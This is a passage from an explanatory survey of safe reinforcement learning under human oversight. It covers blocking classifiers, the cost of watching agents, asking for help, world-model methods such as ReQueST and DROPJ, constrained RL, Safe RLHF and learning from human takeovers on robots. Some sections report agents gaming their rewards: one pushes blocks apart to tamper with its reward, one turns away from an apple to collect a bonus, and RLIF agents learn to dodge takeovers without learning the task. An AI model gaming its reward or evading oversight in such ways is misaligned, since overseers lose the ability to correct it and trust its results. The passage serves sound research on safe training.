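The normal agent attempted a forbidden action about once in 83 episodes. Switching off learning cut that rate by three quarters, and also removing the randomness from the agent's choices brought it to zero. Removing the randomness alone made the attempts more frequent, so random choices can't be the main cause. During normal training, the policy's probability of choosing a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten, even after the agent had mastered the game.

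Learning can't be switched off while the agent still needs to improve, so the classifier has to stay in place. If the agent forgets a danger and attempts the action again, the classifier blocks it, and the agent receives the penalty again without doing any harm. The forgetting test covered only Pong. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited every reward to between −1 and +1, so the penalty could not outweigh the points the agent might gain. This may also explain some of the accidents in that game.

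One way to reduce forgetting is to store safe and dangerous experiences separately and train the agent on equal numbers of both, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) did in *Look Before You Leap*. This keeps examples of danger in the training data even when the agent rarely encounters them.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time with a simple formula:

time = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

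Here a catastrophe is an attempt that the person blocks. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted something forbidden once in 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 such examples:

0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, attempts fell to about one in 100,000 observations. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken

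0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 111 days

of watching around the clock. At eight hours a day, that is 333 days of work to teach a program that a paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen. A careful agent is more expensive to supervise because the person spends almost all of the time watching safe behaviour.

Human oversight takes even longer when some situations are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing it would take a year or more, and conclude that their scheme would not scale to such games in its current form.

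Each factor in the formula can be reduced, within limits. Xu and colleagues spent about 0.1 seconds per label because the dangers were obvious obstacles, and labelling took three to five hours per task. Saunders and colleagues consider 0.1 seconds about the fastest a person can label. A better classifier would need fewer examples, but it would still need enough to catch almost every dangerous action.

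The remaining option is to create dangerous situations more often while the person is watching. In Space Invaders, the agent received penalties for shooting the leftmost barrier, so it stayed to the left of that barrier and never went near the other two. Waiting for it to try shooting them would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes in the centre or on the right. Xu and colleagues started some episodes near the obstacle and withheld penalties so that the agent would not learn to avoid it too soon. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real car it would mean arranging near misses and relying on a person to stop every one.

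### When the last moment is too late

Saunders and colleagues chose only dangers that the agent could avoid at the last moment, so their overseers just had to recognise that something bad was about to happen. Many dangers have to be prevented earlier. An agent about to lose a point in Pong often can't prevent it, because the decisive mistake came hundreds of frames before. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which can brake just before an obstacle if it is moving slowly but not if it is moving fast.

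Xu and colleagues built this difference into a task where a puck has to reach a target without touching a barrier. The puck's top speed is 0.025 units per step. In one version, it can change speed by 0.025 per step, so it can stop at once. In the other, it can change speed by only 0.002 per step, so it slides about 0.15 units over the 12 or 13 steps it needs to stop. In that version, a program that checks only the next step detects the danger when the barrier is 0.025 units away, and by then no action can prevent the collision.

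Their program therefore uses a learned model of the task to simulate what the current policy would do over the next several steps. A classifier trained on human labels scores each predicted state for danger, and if any score is too high, a planner chooses a safer action for the current step. For the slow-braking puck, the program simulates 10 steps. At top speed the puck covers 0.25 units in that time, which leaves enough room to stop. Simulating more steps brought little extra benefit.

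The researchers tested this in simulation on both puck tasks, a robot arm task and two tasks with a four-legged robot. For comparison, they gave Saunders and colleagues' scheme the same classifier and planner but had it check only one step ahead. This one-step scheme kept the quick-braking puck safe but did not reliably protect the agent on the other four tasks. The forward-looking program came close to zero accidents on both puck tasks and greatly reduced them on the others. It also intervened only where the current policy would not have avoided the danger on its own. But someone still has to know roughly how far ahead the program should look, and the learned model has to predict the danger correctly.

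### Asking for help selectively

Saunders and colleagues suggest that if dangers are rare, a person could take breaks while the agent is in familiar, safe territory. They point out that the program that decides when to call the person must not miss any new danger, so this program, rather than the classifier, would need to be almost perfectly reliable.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes agents, trained in simulation, that request help when they seem to be stuck, for example after pushing an object off a table. The helper resets the scene and labels which of the recorded states were beyond recovery. This takes few labels because an agent that is stuck stays stuck until someone helps. Labeling the middle state of the recording therefore shows which half contains the first irrecoverable state. By repeatedly halving the recording, the helper can find that state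 among 1,000 with about 10 labels.

In a maze, the method needed about 3,260 labels for 200,000 states. On two robot-arm tasks, the agents requested 80 and 124 resets, roughly one for every 25,000 steps. This saves a lot of human time, but the agents request help after an accident has happened. A penalty for getting stuck makes later accidents rarer. Requesting help afterward may be acceptable if a robot drops a mug, but not if it hits a person.

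An agent can instead ask before it acts. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains an agent to predict when a supervisor would intervene and to request help at that point. In simulated driving and grid worlds, this took fewer interventions than letting the supervisor decide when to intervene, and fewer than earlier methods in which the agent decides. No real people took part, so the study does not show whether the requests would come early enough for a person to respond.

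In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) work out when such requests can guarantee safety. If an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent ruin, it cannot safely find out which is which without outside information. Their agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Before acting, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the action it is considering. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.

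The guarantee assumes that similar situations carry similar risks. If two situations are a distance x apart, taking the mentor's action for one of them in the other adds at most Lx to the probability of catastrophe, where L is a constant. Under this and some standard assumptions, Plaut and colleagues prove that as the agent's planned running time grows, its total risk gets closer to the mentor's and it asks the mentor for help on a smaller share of steps. The agent can still inherit the mentor's mistakes, because the result only limits its risk relative to the mentor's.

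The saving in human time may be small. If n numbers describe each situation and the agent runs for T steps, the limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constants, an agent would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps with n = 1, but about 534,000 with n = 10. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so an agent that used them directly might have to ask at almost every step. The method also needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar situations, which does not yet exist, and Plaut and colleagues say the method is not ready for practical use. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that also relies on safe mentors to guide exploration, but no computer could run that agent exactly.

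### Automatic guards with a person in reserve

In several recent systems, programs do more of the monitoring. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe constant human vigilance as a bottleneck, because fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long a robot can train. *UniIntervene* (2026) computes a risk score from the recent trend in the robot's prospects. If the score gets too high, a recovery program takes control, and a person steps in only if that fails. In the later *UniIntervene++* (2026), the program that intervenes keeps learning along with the robot's policy. This could keep it from going out of date, as the classifier did in Road Runner, but it might also forget old dangers.

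Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, replace all-or-nothing blocking with gradual correction. Their program watches a simulated car for three warning signs: a mismatch between planned and actual turning, a short time to collision, and unusual laser-sensor readings. It combines them into one score:

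risk = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃)

Each r measures one warning sign from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, one sign at its maximum gives a risk of only 0.33, and all three at their maximum give 0.70. One clear warning can therefore trigger a response only if the threshold is fairly low or the weights are very uneven.

Above the threshold, the car carries out a mixture of the policy's action a and a safer action b:

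executed action = (1 − α)a + αb

If the policy's action is to accelerate at 0.5, the safer action is to brake at −1, and α, the weight on the safer action, is 0.7, the car brakes at −0.55. A person can override the result at any time. In simulated driving, the system still had about 29 safety violations during training, fewer than the other methods compared, including earlier ones with human intervention.

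An agent may commit few safety violations because it acts safely or because its supervisor often intervenes. *GAINS* (2026), a study of robot arms, therefore records both the safety violations during training and the share of steps under intervention. In some of its experiments, people decide when to intervene and a trained program supplies the replacement actions.

Studies that simulate the overseer may also get the timing of interventions wrong. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot in 24 training runs. The robot's next action was about equally good whether or not people intervened. People tended to step in after the robot's progress had stalled for a while, whereas a common kind of simulated overseer reacts to a single bad action. Six learning methods ranked in the same order under a simulated overseer that responded to stalled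 progress as they did under real people.

These were manipulation tasks, and people may react faster to an approaching collision than to a robot that is making no progress. But if their decisions depend on what happened in the last few seconds, a classifier given only the current situation and the proposed action lacks some of the information it needs to imitate those decisions.

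## Can an agent learn what is dangerous before it acts in the real world?

A person who blocks dangerous actions has to keep watching until the agent has attempted enough of them to train a classifier. Those attempts would do no damage in a simulator. Most real tasks have no ready-made simulator, but a program can learn a world model from recordings and use that instead. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes robots that practise in such models instead of the real world, and others that use them to check behaviour before acting.

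An agent can use a world model to predict that a car will leave the road, but it needs a person to tell it that this is bad.

### Questions about things that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST, which asks people about dangers the agent has only imagined. It has five steps:

1. A program trains a world model on recordings of past behaviour, which need no rewards or labels.
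2. It uses the world model to compose short imaginary episodes.
3. A person labels each step of these episodes as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed value, and the reward for a step is the average of these values, weighted by the predicted probabilities.
5. After enough rounds of questions, the agent acts in the real world by planning with the world model and the reward model, much as UBP2 does.

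The program composes four kinds of episode:

- *Uncertain* episodes are those on which the networks disagree most.
- *High-reward* episodes show what the agent would do if it maximised the current reward model. If that includes circling a lagoon, the person can mark it down before any boat does it.
- *Low-reward* episodes show what the reward model considers dangerous. They supply examples of danger that a sensible agent would rarely produce.
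- *Novel* episodes differ from everything the person has labelled so far. They help most at the start, when the networks' disagreement is a poor guide.

An episode can suit its purpose well and still be too strange to judge. The program therefore looks for the episode with the highest value of

J + λ ln p

where J measures how well the episode serves its purpose, p is its probability according to the world model, and λ is the weight on realism. Suppose one episode has J = 5 and a probability of 1 in 1,000, while another has J = 3 and a probability of 1 in 10. With λ = 1, they score −1.9 and 0.7, so the program shows the realistic one. With λ = 0.1, they score 4.3 and 2.8, and it shows the strange one.

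Reddy and colleagues tested this on a small map with a trap in one corner. The agent practised in the opposite corner but started near the trap in later tests. Agents that asked only about their actual practice never learned that the trap existed and failed 75% of the later tests. ReQueST's reward model correctly identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. This worked only with λ = 0, which let the program ask about places that practice never reached. In a racing game, by contrast, the most realistic episodes worked best.

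Simulated users gave all the labels. The recordings used to train the world models came mostly from random movement, which can itself be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues point out that one world model can serve many tasks, so any harm from collecting the recordings would occur only once. They also suggest using recordings of safe behavior provided by people.

### Apples at the edge of a cliff

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent saw a three-dimensional arena in first person and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

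Twenty human contractors recorded the 15,000 starting trajectories by each spending eight hours steering the agent around the arena, with instructions to explore widely and stay away from the edge. To train the reward model, contractors watched imaginary clips and drew a curve under each one. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to the minimum as soon as it got too close to the edge. Drawing the 700 curves took another 10 hours. The first 500 covered random behaviour, and the other 200 covered behaviour that the reward model rated especially high or low.

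Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a conventional agent, depending on the size of the arena. The conventional agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes contractors made while recording, and the researchers had not tried hard to prevent them. When the researchers removed every recording with a fall and repeated the process with new curves, the finished agent was about as safe as before. The agent didn't need to see a fall because people had marked the approach to the edge as bad.

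The ReQueST agent was less capable, however. It ate two apples on average, while the conventional agent, which trained on the true reward, ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one.

In another version of the arena, the danger was tampering with the reward. The conventional agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, and it learned to push them apart instead of looking for apples. The ReQueST agent learned its reward from people's curves, so it gained no reward from moving the blocks, and it was the only agent that could do the task.

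The agent still exploited a hand-written part of its reward. The curves rewarded closeness to apples, so an agent that followed them would have stood beside an apple forever. The researchers therefore added a bonus for when a high predicted reward suddenly dropped, as it would when the agent ate an apple and the apple disappeared. The agent sometimes collected this bonus by walking up to an apple, turning sharply away and turning back.

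Two practical details make the result less encouraging for physical robots. Planning an episode of about 15 seconds took about 15 minutes on 50 machines. The researchers also chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the actual arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world task.

### Five minutes of reckless driving

ReQueST keeps people waiting while it computes each imaginary episode. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes DROPJ, a method in which a person produces the episodes instead. It starts with a world model of a car-racing game, trained on 600 recordings of people playing it. A user then drives inside the world model with the arrow keys, sometimes staying on the road and sometimes deliberately going onto the grass. Ten drives took five minutes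 in total, while ReQueST needed over three minutes of computing for a single 50-step clip of the same game.

Next, the user compares pairs of clips from these drives and gives a safety reason where one applies. The user also marks whether each clip is safe. If only one is, that clip wins with a label of 1. If both are safe, the user picks the better one, which gets a label of 0.75. Two unsafe clips count as a tie.

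These labels go into the usual preference formula, where the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the label. The predicted probability is 0.75 when one clip's total reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the other's. It reaches 1 only if the difference is infinite, so training keeps widening the reward gap between safe and unsafe clips. The learned reward can therefore give a modest advantage to driving faster and a much larger one to staying off the grass.

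Kazantzidis and colleagues compared this with two simpler kinds of feedback. After 20 minutes of labelling, agents trained on preferences scored considerably higher than agents trained on labels that marked single steps as good, unsafe or neutral. Preferences with reasons reduced driving on the grass by a statistically significant amount, but preferences without reasons did not clearly reduce it. Each answer took about 7.9 seconds with reasons and 7.1 to 7.4 without, so 500 answers took about an hour either way.

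The single-step labels may have done badly on safety partly because of their point values. Reaching new road earned 10 points, and hitting grass lost only 1. A step with a 10% chance of reaching new road and a 90% chance of hitting grass therefore still had an expected value of 0.1 points.

The DROPJ car traded some speed for safety. It slowed down in bends and scored significantly lower than the agent trained on preferences with ties but no reasons. A conventional agent scored higher than both, at about 2,800, but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while it learned.

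One person gave most of the feedback, and a second repeated the 600 comparisons for DROPJ. Where both gave an answer, they disagreed on about 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the others, mostly debatable cases. An agent trained on the second person's answers never touched the grass in its ten test drives and scored about 2,090. The method still worked well when the researchers changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but it broke down once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. These results from two careful labellers on a video game show that the method can work, but give little evidence of how often ordinary users would make such errors.

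When there are several dangers, the user has to decide which is most important to avoid. In a version with potholes, putting grass avoidance first kept the car on the road but made it hit more potholes. Putting pothole avoidance first made it hit fewer potholes, but it swerved onto the grass to keep its distance from them. When the researchers added other cars and gave avoiding collisions a lower priority, the car also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

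### When the world model misses a danger

People can judge only what the world model shows them. If the recordings contain no ice, the model will probably show a car gripping an icy bend, and people will approve. More comparisons would only make the reward model more confident in this mistake, as with the robot hand that seemed to hold an object.

Planning makes such errors more likely to matter. The agent in the arena compared 128 imaginary sequences of actions each time it planned. Suppose 50 of them lead over the edge, and the world model independently misses the fall in 2% of such cases. The chance that at least one of the 50 looks safe is

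1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

If that sequence also passes close to an apple, the planner may well choose it. Searching for high reward therefore tends to select sequences the model gets wrong, much as reinforcement learning finds the errors in a frozen reward model.

Rahtz and colleagues had hoped to check an agent's safety by running it in their world model first, but the model's predictions did not stay coherent for a whole episode. When the real blocks were out of view at the start of an episode, the model generated blocks in arbitrary places. The researchers avoided this by starting the agent where it could see the real ones. Apples also appeared and disappeared, which confused the people drawing curves and interfered with the reward model.

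A rough world model can still be good enough for a simple task. With 25 recordings instead of 600, Kazantzidis and colleagues' world model could barely recreate bends, but the DROPJ car drove almost as well as it had with 600. With 10, the car could hardly drive. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass did little harm, but changing both made the car drive much worse, probably because the reward model had learned to recognise safety by colour.

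The recordings therefore need to show the danger, or at least the approach to it. But some dangers come without warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot that holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor and then lets go. They suggest recording a robot dropping plastic cups and hoping that the world model generalizes to porcelain. Larger world models may make this more realistic. Kazantzidis and colleagues cite V-JEPA 2, which researchers trained on over a million hours of video and then refined with robot data.

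### A separate limit on harm

The methods so far combine progress and danger in one reward, so enough progress can make up for some danger. *Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps them apart. The agent still earns reward R, but harmful steps also add to a *cost* C, and training tries to

maximise the expected R, subject to expected C ≤ d

where d is the permitted cost. The usual way to enforce the limit is a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a penalty weight that changes during training. (It is unrelated to ReQueST's weight on realism.) The agent maximises R − λC, and after each round the program updates the multiplier:

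λ ← max(0, λ + η(average C − d))

Here η is the step size. The penalty grows while the cost is over the limit and shrinks when it is under.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, for a reward of 10 and an average cost of 4, or carefully, for a reward of 6 and no cost. The limit is 1, λ starts at 0, and η is 0.1. Driving fast is worth 10 − 4λ, so the robot chooses it until λ passes 1. Each fast round adds 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3 to λ. After four rounds λ is 1.2 and driving fast is worth 5.2, less than the 6 for driving carefully, so the robot switches to driving carefully.

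The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance, but someone still has to specify which behaviour counts as unsafe. For a car, that would include aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking, which people can recognise more easily than they can define.

### Learning the cost from people's judgements

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, learn the cost function from labels on stretches of behaviour. A judge marks a stretch as unsafe if anything in it was unsafe. Every step gets its stretch's label, and a network learns how often each situation appears in safe and unsafe stretches. A situation gets a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise.

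This rule tends to be too strict. If a harmless piece of road appears in 40 safe stretches and 60 unsafe ones, perhaps because it lies just before a dangerous junction, the agent learns to avoid it. With enough data, the rule is never too lenient, so an agent that stays within the learned limit also stays within the true one. Shorter stretches reduce the error but require more labels.

On seven of 11 simulated tasks, agents reached about 80% of the performance of the best agent that knew the true cost. A cost learned with one robot also worked for a robot with a different body, without new feedback. However, all the feedback came from a program that used the true cost. On the hardest tasks, which involved obstacles or traffic, the program labelled every step, which would be a lot of work for a person.

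Comparisons create the opposite problem, because a model can rank episodes correctly and still underestimate their costs. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that one accident often leads to others, so a few episodes have very large costs. Suppose nine trips each have a cost of 0 and a tenth has a cost of 100, for an average of 10. A model that gives the tenth trip a cost of 30 and the others 0 still ranks all ten correctly, but its average is 3. If the limit is an average of 5, the agent seems safe when its true average is twice the limit.

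Li and colleagues therefore also ask whether each episode was safe, and require the estimated cost of unsafe episodes to exceed the limit by a margin δ. Under the standard formula, an episode whose estimated cost is 1 above the limit has a 73% chance of being unsafe. With δ = 1, the chance is only 50%, so training raises the estimate further. The table shows the true cost of the finished agents on three simulated navigation tasks, with the return in brackets.

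| How the agent learned the cost | Reach a goal (limit 20) | Push an object (limit 35) | Press buttons (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knew the true cost | 20.7 (23.5) | 36.2 (4.8) | 38.3 (9.0) |
| Standard preference formula | 27.0 (24.3) | 41.9 (4.1) | 50.8 (9.0) |
| Chirra and colleagues' method | 8.2 (5.8) | 20.1 (1.1) | 4.3 (−2.0) |
| Li and colleagues' method | 18.5 (23.4) | 34.9 (3.2) | 37.5 (8.7) |

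The standard formula exceeded the limit on every task, while Chirra and colleagues' method was so cautious that it achieved little. It had done much better in their own tests, with a return of 24.7 on a similar goal task, close to the 26.2 achieved with a known cost. They had used a looser limit of 40 and labelled every step, so the poor result here may be due more to labelling longer stretches than to the method as a whole. Li and colleagues' approach achieved the best balance, but it assumes that the judges make no mistakes.

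### Helpful answers and harmful ones

The best-known use of a learned cost is in language models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers check each answer against 14 categories of harm, then compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed reply to someone who asks how to become a serial killer can be judged more helpful but less harmless than another reply. Workers agreed with each other more often on these separate questions (69% and 67%) than on a single overall preference (62%).

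The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm labels and comparisons. In the cost model, a score above zero counts as harmful. After three rounds of training with a Lagrange multiplier, the share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the answers more helpful. The researchers tried seven fixed penalties in place of the multiplier, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

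Dai and colleagues first required every answer to meet the limit. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they instead limited the average cost and added an adjustable safety margin. Without a margin, 99 answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 50 would pass, since their average is −0.49.

Later work tries to close this gap. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that replaces the average limit with a high-confidence guarantee, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach to models that handle images. Li and colleagues tested their margin on a language model with 1 billion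 parameters. On harmlessness, an AI judge preferred its answers to a reference model's answers 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF.

Labeling safety separately also takes extra work. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) tries to learn safety from ordinary preferences that mix several unknown aims.

A harmful answer written during this kind of training reaches only the people and programs that evaluate it, but a robot's harmful action has already happened by the time anyone assesses the harm.

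### Harm while the limit takes effect

The delivery robot exceeded its limit in all of its first four rounds, before the penalty was large enough to slow it down. It would exceed the limit again, because each careful round lowers λ by 0.1. After three careful rounds, λ is back to 0.9 and the robot drives fast, which raises λ to 1.2 and restarts the cycle. The long-run average cost is (4 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1, exactly the limit, but the cost in every fourth round is four times the limit.

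Real policies change more gradually, but they show both problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy may break its limits while the multiplier is still adapting. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) likewise says that the method does not guarantee strict compliance until training has converged. In Chirra and colleagues' driving tasks, the untrained agent was so unsafe that nearly every long stretch of driving would have been labelled unsafe. The agent had to cause harm in the simulator before it could learn which behaviour was unsafe.

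Researchers have made the multiplier steadier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering to reduce the swings, but tests it only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a limit for each state instead of a single limit on the average. Its agents broke the limits less often during training than agents with a standard multiplier, but still broke them sometimes.

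Constrained Policy Optimization, an older method, checks each change to the policy before accepting it. If the change would push the estimated cost over the limit, the program shrinks or redirects it. This keeps the policy close to the limit throughout training, provided the cost estimates are accurate. A cost model that estimates an average of 3 when the true average is 10 would let the harmful change through. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises that physical systems often still need a separate safeguard on individual actions, during and after training.

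## What happens when people take over real robots during training?

When a physical robot is training, a person often supervises its actions and can take the controls. If the robot is about to damage something, the person steers it away and then gives control back. The robot learns more from a takeover than from having the action blocked, although blocking also prevents the damage and a classifier can learn to imitate it.

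When a person takes over, the robot gets experience near success. In the maze with 20 forks, an agent that chooses at random reaches the goal about once in a million attempts. If a person steers it through the first 17 forks and lets go, it succeeds once in eight attempts. People usually step in because the robot is doing badly, so the timing of a takeover also indicates that the robot's last few actions were probably poor, even if the person's own correction is clumsy.

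### How HIL-SERL learns from takeovers

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms from camera images. To teach an arm to push a memory card into a motherboard, for example, it goes through four steps:

1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A network learns from them to recognise success. It supplies the main reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise.
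2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The arm practises, choosing ten actions a second. The operator watches and can take over at any moment with a 3D mouse.
4. Meanwhile, a learning algorithm keeps updating the policy from two stores of experience. One holds the demonstrations and the takeovers. The other holds everything that happened during practice, including the takeovers.

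The algorithm is *off-policy*, which means that it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. It estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action and moves the estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. Once the arm has seen a success, value therefore spreads back to the actions that led to it. With a reward of 1 and the discount of 0.97 used for the memory card, an action ten steps before success is worth 0.74, and one 100 steps before is worth only 0.05. A takeover that brings the card close to the slot produces experience in the region where the signal is strongest.

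The algorithm draws half of each training batch from each store. If the first store holds 2,000 demonstration steps and the second holds 32,000 of the arm's own steps, each demonstration step is drawn 16 times as often as each of the arm's. Human experience therefore stays influential, but the algorithm uses the reward to judge which actions are good, so the arm can improve on the operator.

How the operator intervenes also matters. Luo and colleagues recommend that operators make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these make the algorithm overestimate values early in training. The algorithm may then assign a high value to a situation from which only the operator could have recovered.

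### A hundred successes in a hundred trials

For comparison, the researchers trained HG-DAgger, an imitation method that copies the operator's corrections, with the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of takeovers. For flipping an object, the imitation method learned from 200 demonstrations instead of takeovers. The table shows five of the twelve tasks.

| Task | HIL-SERL training | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
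|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Install a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Assemble a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on each of the twelve tasks, while imitation learning averaged a 49.7% success rate. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt. HuGE's sock-sorting robot, which people guided with clicks, needed 20 hours or more, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

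Discounting later rewards explains much of the gain in speed. Inserting the card in 4.8 seconds instead of 8.3 saves 35 steps, which makes the discounted reward for success almost three times as large at the start of the attempt. Imitation methods don't reward speed in this way.

Takeovers were essential on some tasks and unnecessary on others. Given 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, the arm inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled the dashboard, but it flipped the object every time. Takeovers were impractical when the arm used a whip to knock one block out of a Jenga tower, so it learned that task from 30 demonstrations and its own practice.

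A perfect score in 100 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The starting positions varied by only a few centimetres in most tasks, and the researchers did not test the arms in unstructured surroundings. People had to provide the demonstrations and the examples of success, watch the training and sometimes reset the scene. The share of steps under human control fell to zero by the end of training on the tasks for which the paper plots it.

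### Treating a takeover as a bad mark

A correction that prevents an accident isn't always worth copying. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that imitates the driver learns to brake at the last moment. It would be better for the car to learn to avoid getting so close.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore bases its reward on the start of a takeover. The action just before the takeover gets −1, and every other action gets 0. With a discount of 0.9, an action that leads to a takeover five steps later has a value of −0.59, so the car learns to avoid the situation that led to the takeover as well as the final mistake. The method needs no task reward and does not assume that the person's correction is good.

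The researchers first tested this with simulated overseers that performed the tasks badly but judged the robot's actions using a separate, often better, estimate of each action's value. In the table, 100 is a reference expert's score.

| Task | Overseer's own level | Imitation | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 28.3 |
| Walk on two legs | About 20 | 11.9 | 102.9 | 19.1 |
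| Hop on one leg | About 15 | 25.2 | 108.0 | 75.1 |

The poor results with random takeovers on the first two tasks show that much of the information lies in when the overseer takes over. The paper's theory supports this. Suppose the best possible return is 100, the overseer's skill would earn 20, and a policy that matched their judgement would earn 90. Apart from an error term, imitation is guaranteed to fall short of the best return by no more than 80, and RLIF by no more than 10. This assumes that the overseer's takeovers reliably reflect the better judgement, and RLIF did worse in simulation when that judgement was less accurate.

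With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in 20 minutes, with a 100% success rate. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate.

However, a robot can learn to avoid takeovers without learning the task. Suppose a robot succeeds in half of its attempts and triggers a takeover in the other half. Its average reward is −0.5 per attempt, while a robot that hovers harmlessly gets 0 if nobody intervenes. *GAINS*, the robot-arm study that counts safety violations, ran the original RLIF on a simulated cabinet and found that performance fell sharply after about 3,000 steps because the agent had learned mainly to avoid takeovers. *GAINS* adds 10 points for success, which would raise the first robot's average to at least 4.5 points per attempt. An alert operator could also discourage hovering by taking over whenever the robot stalls.

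### Cars and mobile robots

In driving, a person can judge almost every moment, so a method may manage without a reward for reaching the destination. Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) learns a driving policy this way, from takeovers alone. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, build on the same idea. During a takeover, their program records the person's action a_h and the action the robot wanted to take, a_n, and reduces the loss

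(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

This pushes the value of the person's action towards 1 and that of the rejected action towards −1. Off-policy learning then spreads these values to earlier actions, much as it spreads the reward for success in HIL-SERL. The robot also learns to imitate the person's actions directly.

The researchers trained two real robots, one with four legs and one with wheels. The tasks were to move forward without hitting anything, including people who suddenly stepped in front, and to follow a person at a distance. Training took at most 15 minutes, with no reward or earlier training.

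The crash tests took place in a driving simulator, where a trained program stood in for the human overseer. After 40,000 steps, conventional reinforcement learning had learned hardly anything useful. The new method completed more journeys than HACO and needed fewer takeovers. But the crash rate came from test drives without the overseer, so it measures how safely the car drove after training, not the harm it did while learning. The overseer itself crashed in about 10% of its own drives.

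HACO did much worse on robot arms. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on three real tasks, and the trained arm succeeded in 0%, 6% and 4% of trials. They attribute this to HACO's lack of a task reward. Without one, an arm can avoid obvious mistakes for a long time and never put the object where it belongs.

### Late and clumsy corrections

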